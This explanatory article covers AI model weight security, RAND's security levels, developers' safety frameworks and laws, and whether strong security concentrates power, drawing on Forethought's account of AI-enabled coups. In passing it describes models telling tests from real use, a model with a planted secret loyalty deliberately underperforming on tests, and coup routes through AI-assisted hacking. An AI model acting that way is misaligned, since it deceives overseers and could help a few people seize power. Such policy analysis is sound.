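# Model Weight Security and the Concentration of AI Power

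## Model weights, security levels and concentrated power

Model weight security is the protection of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model against theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, plan to guard them more closely as they become more dangerous, because a stolen model could help its new owner break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. Critics worry that these plans could leave too much power with the people who control a guarded model. If it can do work that no other model can match, they may gain power that nobody else can resist.

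### What a thief gets, and what a thief still needs

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts its training data well. To answer a question, a program turns the user's text into numbers, uses the weights to perform calculations on them, and turns the result back into text. Engineers call this process inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves.

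Nearly all of the expense of an AI model comes before its weights exist. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND whose terminology later work has adopted, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model is far cheaper, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens by the report's estimate, where a token is about three-quarters of a word. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief who copies the weights also benefits from the data and research that went into the model, and the copy cannot be recalled. By 2024, at least one model that ranked among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly, and arguably two had. The press reports that RAND cites concern a model from Meta in 2023 and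 one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

A thief still needs the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. This is a weak obstacle, since an engineer can memorize the architecture and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights. Computing power costs more. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) priced the hardware for two open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 in total. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed eight of a newer type, for about $256,000. A thief would also have to pay for servers, electricity and staff who can set up and tune the system. These are early 2025 prices for models of that time, but they give a fair idea of how much less it costs to run a model than to make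 one.

That money buys a single installation. Running thousands of copies at once takes something closer to a data centre, and probably few thieves other than governments have one available. The file also doesn't contain the knowledge needed to build the model's successor. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, that knowledge is in source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of it can pass to an outsider in a short conversation. The thief therefore gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer goes on to train better ones.

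### The five security levels

How well a company guards its weights can only be judged against a particular kind of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights (from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins) and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. From this it built a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in which each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

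| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Login with more than one proof of identity; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage of weights on servers only, never on personal devices; compulsory reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | A narrow software interface as the only route to the weights; approval by several people for sensitive operations |
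| SL4 | The routine operations of leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that shield the weights even while the model runs |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

The limit on outgoing data at SL4 works because the weights of a large model fill terabytes, while its answers are mostly short pieces of text. A physical cap can let the answers through and still make stealing all the weights very slow. At one megabyte a second, an attacker would need about fifteen days to extract the 1.3 terabytes of DeepSeek v3. At a tenth of that rate, it would take about five months, during which the defenders might notice the theft. The experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and easy to work with, while others expected it to fail against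 attackers and seriously harm legitimate work.

SL5 requires only that a system could plausibly be claimed to stop most of the operations in the class it covers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with input from AI companies and government specialists, describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The draft is meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

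Some requirements of the strictest security levels directly affect who can use a model. The network in the SL5 draft supports training, research and use within the company but has no connection to the outside world, so a model that runs only there cannot serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating AI research, which they expect to earn more from using the model in its own laboratories than from selling access to it. A developer could keep a less isolated copy for customers, but RAND thought that serving a model to the public at SL5 would require further research. The experts also disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary or impractical.

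RAND limited its study to the theft, copying and imitation of weights and excluded the misuse of legitimate access, so a company could meet SL5 and still use its model however its leaders wished. Many of the measures from SL3 upwards do restrain employees, and the SL5 draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, but these rules don't bind a chief executive who can waive them.

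### Custody, service and guardrail-free use

Custody means possessing the weights themselves. Almost no one who uses a leading commercial model has it. Users send text to the developer's computers through a website or programming interface and receive text in return. Solaiman and colleagues note that this arrangement lets the provider monitor requests, limit their number, block a user and shut down misuse. A person who runs a copy on their own hardware avoids all of these controls. They can also keep the same version for as long as they like, whereas the provider of a service can change the model without notice, which matters to a hospital or ministry that depends on it.

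A developer can guard a model's weights closely and still let very large numbers of people use the model. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so only OpenAI and its hosting partners can run it on their own machines, but anyone willing to pay per token has been able to use it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. These people's accounts don't contain the weights, so a thief who broke into one could take only the user's conversations.

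Those users, however, reach a model with safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block dangerous questions and answers. A guardrail-free model is a version without that training or those filters. A thief who has the weights can leave out the filters and train away the refusals, and this further training takes little data and computing power compared with the original training. The developer already has the weights and can run the model in whatever form it likes.

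Using a model without guardrails doesn't require having its weights either. A company could give a trusted employee or an intelligence agency an unfiltered account while keeping the weights on its servers. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how evenly a model spreads power, since hundreds of millions of people might have a version that won't write a working cyberweapon while a few dozen have one that will.

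### Who could hold the power

Power concentration occurs when a small group gains political, military or economic power that others can no longer check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines it more broadly as any AI-driven build-up of power and resources among those who own or can use powerful systems, where this leads to unequal benefits. An AI company that merely becomes very rich may meet this broader definition, but it does not meet the narrower one as long as courts, voters, competitors or its own staff can still stop it.

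*Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, covers the far end of the scale, where a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. The world is a long way from this. No country earns more than a quarter of global output, and the revenue of Walmart, the largest company by that measure, is about 0.6% of it. The article's main reason for expecting a change is that AI could replace human labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such undertakings have to persuade many people that the work is at least acceptable. With a large enough AI workforce, they would not have to, and those with the best model would gain the most.

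A company could hold this power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the AI systems that companies use internally, raises the possibility that a developer could acquire abilities that previously belonged to states, such as advanced cyberweapons and sophisticated intelligence analysis, without the democratic checks that states are supposed to have. Commercial success may strengthen the company's position. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which more data improves models, better models attract more users, and those users generate more data.

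A few people inside the company are a different case, because their interests can diverge from those of its shareholders, board and staff. 80,000 Hours expects access to become more restricted as capabilities become more dangerous. This could prevent catastrophic misuse, but if companies restrict access badly, only a few executives or officials will be able to use the strongest models, which some researchers regard as a route to a coup. According to its article, better security concentrates power somewhat by slowing the spread of AI to other actors, but it also makes it harder for an insider to plant a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person's or group's interests. 80,000 Hours expects security to reduce concentration on balance, but this is a judgement in a footnote, with no estimate of the size of either effect.

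Governments are the remaining candidate. They could gain access to weights by contract or take custody of them by law, and RAND includes military takeover in its list of ways to steal weights. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without government help, so a company that wants protection from foreign spies may end up with its own government much closer to its weights. Whether this is reassuring depends on the government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* associates the concentration of power in the state with surveillance and automated administration, and notes that democracies have also spent more on AI surveillance. 80,000 Hours adds that stronger official oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

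None of this shows that concentrated access must end badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly holds that anyone arguing that concentration leads to catastrophe has to explain how influence turns into harm and why the available means of correction fail. Wide diffusion has its own difficulty, since it is unclear whether anyone can monitor powerful capabilities once many people have them.

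### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it applies as its models become more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to legally require some of these practices.

These policies center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. For instance, a developer might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs protection from criminal groups and disloyal staff, which is roughly SL3. The developer then tests each new model for that ability and applies the stronger safeguards if the model has it or the tests are inconclusive. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that new models would give novices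 meaningful help with such weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

The procedure depends on reliable tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. The procedure also relies on the developer's judgement. In the SL5 draft, the organisation itself chooses the thresholds past which a model needs the strongest protection. Developers have set different thresholds and attached different levels of security to them.

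## What safety frameworks require as models grow more capable

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI call for different levels of weight security for a model with a given ability, and they differ in whether they promise that protection or only recommend it.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, SL3 once AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress, and SL4 for a model that could do the work of any team of AI researchers at Google. These recommendations are for the whole field, because one company's precautions achieve little if a rival's equally capable model is easy to steal.

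OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out the company's own list of security controls. It has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The controls for a model that reaches High include layered defences, restricted staff access and independent security audits. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified strong enough controls. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

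Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, lists both the measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do and the measures it believes all leading developers would have to take to keep the risk of catastrophe low. The company's own commitment is based on ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a package of safeguards it has applied to its stronger models since May 2025. SL4 appears only among the recommendations to the industry.

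| Developer and threshold | Security called for | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | SL2 | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind: AI progress about twice as fast | SL3 | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind: automation of any AI research team | SL4 | Recommendation |
| OpenAI: High | OpenAI's own list of controls | Commitment, adjustable if rivals do less |
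| OpenAI: Critical | Controls still to be specified, with a halt until then | Commitment, adjustable if rivals do less |
| Anthropic: help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 or better | Commitment |
| Anthropic: help with novel weapons of these kinds | ASL-3 or better | Commitment |
| | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation |
| Anthropic: automated research | Security research projects; central logs of AI development | Company plan with revisable goals |
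| | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation |

The lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds concerns models that help people with something like an undergraduate science degree. The higher one concerns models that help a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. For example, if a normal year brought three times as much computing power and algorithms that used it three times as efficiently, the joint effect would equal a ninefold increase in computing power, and a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic has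 revised this definition twice since February 2026 and admits that it has proven hard to pin down. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed.

The recommended SL4 also depends on who remains outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, because developers would calibrate their defences to the strongest plausible attackers there. Companies and states inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights, so a good agreement between rivals could reduce the security each needs.

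Anthropic, unlike the other two companies, has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model that is dangerous only because it can break into computer networks would not trigger any of the security measures in Anthropic's table. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company removed its references to cyber operations in February 2026 without explanation, although these had never been a full category.

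### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic used to describe its policy in firmer terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that would keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with the two sets of measures and moved SL4 into the recommendations. The wording on SL4 has not changed since.

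The main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build better defences while others carry on without them, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds were more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. This left the company with a weak case for asking others to act, at a time when governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

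Anthropic's remaining reason was that the safeguards for levels above ASL-3 might be impossible without collective action, although it had introduced ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost. As an example, it cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

That citation concerns SL5, but Anthropic turned SL4 into a recommendation. RAND's judgement shows that a company cannot reach SL5, the top of the scale, by itself. It does not show that Anthropic could not reach SL4, so the case for downgrading SL4 has to rest on its cost and on what competitors do.

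Williams and Freund, who work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI but wrote in their own names, found that Anthropic had weakened its future security commitments without lowering any protection already in place. The old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed the company to relax them if competitors lacked similar ones, whereas the new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which the company will strengthen if others do so or if it has a clear lead. The option to relax safeguards made all of the old policy's commitments conditional in principle, and Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

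Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively, because the change to Anthropic's policy makes it more likely that the company will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They came to view it more favourably because they prefer an honest account of constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause. In return for the weaker commitments, the company now publishes a safety roadmap with dated goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Williams and Freund value both but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

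The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argues that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep the world safe, a company that does less is not doing enough. Anthropic would answer that no company can make the industry safe alone. For weight theft, that is a good answer when several companies have similar models, because a thief who fails at one can try another. It is much weaker when one company is well ahead, because that company's defences largely determine whether anybody can steal a model of that strength.

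Under its policy, Anthropic commits to requiring a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk if it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The argument would follow Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, and the company would delay development and deployment as needed to make it. The commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic is therefore closest to being required to meet SL4 when it alone has a model of that strength, which is also when critics worry most about who controls the model.

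### Power and access in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for power concentration. Its description of automated research comes closest, covering fields where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic does not discuss the possibility that it might gain this power itself. The policy's definition of catastrophic risk includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could cover a seizure of power by a developer's leaders but would be much harder to apply to a slow, lawful accumulation of power.

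The policy does address misuse by leaders. At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy and controls that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from evading it. The recommendation also covers unauthorised changes to models and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. It is unusually direct for an AI company, but it has the same standing as SL4. Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. The recommended controls would stop a chief executive from breaking the usage policy, but they would do less to prevent misuse if the policy already allowed what the chief executive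 wanted to do.

Anthropic's commitment to ASL-3 is narrower. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop. It reasoned that the danger at that stage came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a technique for evading the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but it does not apply to a seizure of power, which might require only a few people with an unguarded model.

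Senior officials at Anthropic also hold authority over the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to help oversee the company. Anthropic needs the board and the trust to approve the report only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The trust has some independent influence because it can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

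Version 3.4 contains a small example of security reducing the number of people who can check the company. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to the complete Risk Report. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 employees, and the others receive a version with minimal redactions. The company explained that some information important to the risk assessment is also highly sensitive, and that as the company grows, it needs stricter limits on which employees can see what.

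The policy does not require Anthropic to share access to a model when its weights become more secure. It mentions access mainly as something to control. Anthropic may exempt trusted users from the model's filters but does not have to, and rivals, governments and the public have no claim to use a model that the company keeps for itself. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of these greater risks within 30 days.

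### Duties under European and Californian law

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk" because they could cause harm on a very large scale, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories specify which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and outside groups that do not work for a government, and adopt measures to match. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

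The Code also asks signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their models to look for systemic risks. It does not give competitors, public bodies or ordinary users a right to benefit from what the models can do, and it does not require wider access in exchange for tighter security.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply with modest protections if it describes them accurately and maintains them. Developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. SB 53 does not require companies that secure their weights to give outsiders access to their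 models. It provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would give researchers computing power but no right to run a company's secured model.

Williams and Freund observe that company frameworks served as a foundation for these laws. But a company does not automatically reduce its legal duties by weakening its voluntary policy. Anthropic describes how it meets those duties in a separate compliance framework. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November 2026 for a stricter law that would make companies assess security risks before they train a new leading model or use it internally. The law would let regulators block either step if they found the risk unacceptable.

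### Security in practice

Companies publish little about their defences, partly because details would help attackers. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of controls that it planned in October 2024 for ASL-3. Several people would have to authorise access to the weights, and the access would be temporary. Researchers would work with tools that did not expose the weights directly. Fake weights would serve as bait to expose intruders. Anthropic did not present these plans as binding. ASL-3 also excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, which suggests that it falls somewhat short of RAND's SL3, which should stop disloyal employees.

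Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company had planned to study how its work would function under extreme security, including the kind of isolated networks that SL5 requires. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase from May to September so that staff could work on general security improvements. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

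By October Anthropic had built prototype environments, run work in them to measure how much they reduced productivity, and begun adding some of the necessary controls to its real systems. It planned to run models in isolated environments soon, but had done little on physical security, which was also part of the original goal. A second project produced a way to check that an answer comes from a particular set of weights, which would help expose an attacker who had secretly altered a model. Anthropic now applies digital signatures to all of its internal model traffic for this purpose, and these have so far caught one harmless fault.

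*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. An outside review suggests that Anthropic could have made the declaration sooner. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had access to unpublished company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

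By its own assessment, then, Anthropic has reached the point at which it recommends SL4 and controls on the chief executive. It does not claim to have either in its published statements about its defences. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment with human values. Mathur reports that Anthropic has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it shows both that Anthropic did a great deal of work and that much needed repair even with ASL-3 already in place.

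Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development.

Outsiders cannot easily verify the training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The newsletter still accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits important information. At least one external reviewer must then see each section of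 the fuller text and publish an assessment. The reviewers judge the company's evidence and reasoning, but the policy does not require them to test its defences.

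## The argument that weight security makes capability exclusive

Most criticism of developers' defences is about whether they are strong enough. Some critics have the opposite worry, that strong defences would leave the most capable models in too few hands. Their argument has four premises:

1. As models become more capable, developers have to protect the weights more strictly.
2. Stricter protection leaves fewer people able to hold a model or use it in full.
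3. People with exclusive access to a sufficiently capable model, meaning that they can use abilities nobody else can match, gain power that others cannot check.
4. Safety frameworks require nothing that offsets this.

If all four are true, a developer that raises security and does nothing else can worsen the concentration of power. Security may still be worth having, and in many cases it may have no effect on who holds power.

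Versions of this argument are several years old. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, warned that restrictions in the name of safety could leave humanity's most powerful technology to groups rich enough to train models or unscrupulous enough to steal them. Good weight security would shut out the thieves, leaving only the groups rich enough to train models. In 2026, *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, published by the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, similarly argued that efforts to keep dangerous models away from bad actors concentrate power over AI in a few Silicon Valley companies and distract from strengthening the computer systems that attackers would target.

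Both pieces argue against access restrictions in general. A company can guard its weights more closely without changing who may use the model, so an objection to weight security in particular depends on the second premise.

The frameworks largely support the first and fourth premises. Developers call for more security as models improve, although SL4 is only a recommendation, and none of the three companies promises to share access in return. Anthropic's recommended controls on chief executives would offset some of the danger if the company adopted them. It remains disputed whether security narrows access and whether narrow access is as dangerous as the critics think.

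The phrase "hold a model or use it in full" also groups having a copy of the weights with having full use of the model. Power comes mainly from use, and an unfiltered account gives full use without a copy of the weights. The argument mostly fails if security reduces the number of people who hold the weights but not the number who can use the model in full.

### How stricter security narrows access

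The clearest effect of weight security is that a model needing even modest protection cannot be released openly, because anyone could then download the weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, wrote in 2024 that private control of the most advanced models could continue to concentrate economic power, but it was uncertain how far open weights would change this. Security makes less difference if the developer would have kept the weights private anyway for commercial reasons, as a company selling access to its best model might.

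Security also reduces the number of organisations that can run a model themselves. On his blog, the security engineer Muffett discusses a set of recommendations, one of which is to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems. He would treat a company's strategy documents or personnel database in much the same way, but he thinks software developers compete best by giving their work away. A developer following the recommendation would hesitate to let customers install the model in their own data centres. Customers could still use the model as a service, which is worse than having a copy but much better than having no access.

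The same list recommends reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights, as some of RAND's experts did. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that almost all uses of AI, including those of the companies' own researchers, require no direct access to the weights. He imagines a data centre as a vault with a few narrow channels through which questions enter and answers leave. He also compares the weights to the private keys behind internet encryption. Billions of people rely on the most valuable keys to send email and buy things safely, though very few can access them.

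Direct access still matters for changing the model, for example to remove its refusals or insert a secret loyalty. Giving fewer people this access reduces the number who could tamper with the model, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who might notice the tampering.

A developer may also compartmentalise its research, so that each team knows only its own part. Brundage expects this to slow progress because fewer people examine each problem. The effect on the concentration of power is mixed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends dividing development among separate teams because this makes it harder for anyone to insert a secret loyalty. In a podcast interview about the report (AXRP episode 46, 2025), Davidson gave the example that a team cannot train a model to pass the tests for hidden loyalties if it cannot see the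 tests' code. But staff who see only their own part may not realise how capable the whole system has become. The few people who oversee all the teams then know far more than anyone who might object to their plans.

Delayed release is probably the most important way that weight security makes capability exclusive. A model that runs only on the isolated network described in the SL5 draft cannot serve the public. Forethought notes that companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and expects these delays to lengthen if concerns about safety and security grow. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that companies increasingly restrict releases on security grounds.

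In this debate, however, "security" often means something other than protection against theft. The magazine Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) identifies three pressures on American developers to restrict their best models: competitors may distil a model by training their own on its answers, customers may misuse it, and there may be too little computing power to serve everyone. In *Cut Off* (2026), Leicht likewise expects access to leading models to become "scarce and selective". A developer with perfectly protected weights would still face all three pressures, so critics who attribute every restricted release to weight security overstate its role.

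The last mechanism is an exemption for leaders. Forethought expects companies to restrict even their own employees' use of the most dangerous abilities. A chief executive could then demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, arguing that the restrictions waste time or that the monitoring creates legal risk. A head of state or military leader could demand the same in the name of national security. Employees would find it hard to refuse. The restriction would give a few people exclusive use only if it were strict and a leader could waive it. A rule that also binds the chief executive would make exclusive use harder for everyone.

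Developers may not always need to exclude people to protect a model from them. Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* suggests that powerful AI could make insider threats much simpler to contain, partly through better monitoring. This would also help against outsiders, since most of their attacks involve impersonating an insider at some point. Redwood presents this only as a plausible hypothesis. If it is correct, a company could be highly secure while many employees continue to use its strongest model under observation.

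### Security and secrecy

Protecting a model's weights from theft is different from keeping the model's existence and capabilities secret. A company could publish detailed test results for a model that it keeps on an isolated network. It could also hide a model from the public after a foreign intelligence agency has already stolen it. The agency would then know more about the model than the legislators, competitors and voters who might restrain the company.

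Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any mental work a person can. Kokotajlo expected that the first company to build AGI would, by default, keep it secret for months while using it to build stronger systems. Only the company's leaders, security staff and a few teams would know what it could do. His two main objections, neither of which depends on how hard the weights are to steal, were that too few specialists would be in a position to notice if the system was not behaving as intended, and that a handful of leaders could gain enormous power before outsiders could respond.

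Security gives companies a reason to be secretive. Even by announcing a new model, a company lets foreign spies know that it has something worth stealing. But a company can usually say what a model is able to do without revealing how to reach its weights, so requiring companies to disclose abilities weakens security much less than requiring them to disclose defences.

In April 2025 Forethought wrote that no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models used only internally. California's SB 53 and Anthropic's current policy have since introduced some disclosure about internal use, but it remains possible, in Forethought's more troubling scenario, for a model with a secret loyalty to do badly on tests deliberately. An honest report of the results would then mislead readers. People cannot check a power they do not know about, so secrecy supports the third premise more directly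 than security does.

### From exclusive access to a coup

Forethought's report gives the fullest account of why exclusive access would be dangerous. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. If everyone had such AI, a small group would find it hard to take over a country because others could use theirs to resist. The danger arises when a few people can use much more capable AI than everyone else.

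Forethought expects the gap to open in two ways, first because fewer companies or government programmes will build leading models. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. Once a model exists, serving another customer is cheap, so the industry has many features of a natural monopoly. A company that automates AI research before its competitors might also improve its models too quickly for them to keep up. Finally, a government might merge the leading projects into one, partly to keep their models from terrorists and rival states. Forethought thinks a merger could create a lead of many years, so this is the report's strongest link between security and concentration. A project with a long lead could extend it by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

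The gap can also open inside a company. Today, many researchers need a powerful model to do their jobs. If AI could do the research by itself, the company could replace them and leave only senior leaders with access. Those leaders also allocate the company's computing power, so they could run far more copies of a model for their own projects than anyone else.

Getting from there to political power requires bypassing soldiers and officials. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect their colleagues to be as well. In his AXRP interview, Davidson explained this with an idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they tend to join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, for example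 by seizing a radio station and announcing that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts them, even officers who dislike the coup may conclude that everyone else has accepted it, so a small fraction of the armed forces can be enough to succeed.

Forethought describes several ways exclusive access to advanced AI could help plotters seize power. A group with far better hacking abilities than anyone else could disable or take control of autonomous weapons, especially if one developer's AI had designed most of them with the same flaws. A company with advanced AI and robots could quickly design and manufacture its own weapons without human workers who might report it. Plotters could also use more conventional methods that do not require robot soldiers. A head of state might use superior political strategy, propaganda and legal analysis to win elections and gradually remove the limits on their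 power, or a few officers might hack military communications to make it look as if a coup had already succeeded.

The steps in this account assume very different levels of technology:

| Step | AI that it assumes |
|---|---|
| A few companies build the strongest models and use them before release | Today's |
| Rising costs reduce the number of leading developers | Today's |
| Automated research gives one project a very large lead | Far beyond today's, although automation has begun |
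| AI replaces the employees who might object | Far beyond today's |
| AI surpasses the best human experts at strategy, persuasion and hacking | Far beyond today's in general |
| A group seizes military force without soldiers | Far beyond today's, with robots or autonomous weapons in large numbers |

Hacking is a partial exception. According to the Stimson Center, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos had unprecedented capabilities for cyberattacks. One of the relevant abilities is therefore arriving before the others, though it is a long way from being able to take over an army.

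In his AXRP interview, Davidson was more cautious about whether exclusive access would be enough, calling it "a lot less clear" that a head of state could stage a coup with that alone. The obvious use would be to get advice on installing loyal AI throughout the government and armed forces. Without loyal AI in place, a coup would probably need something like a secret factory for extremely advanced weapons, which he acknowledged was closer to science fiction.

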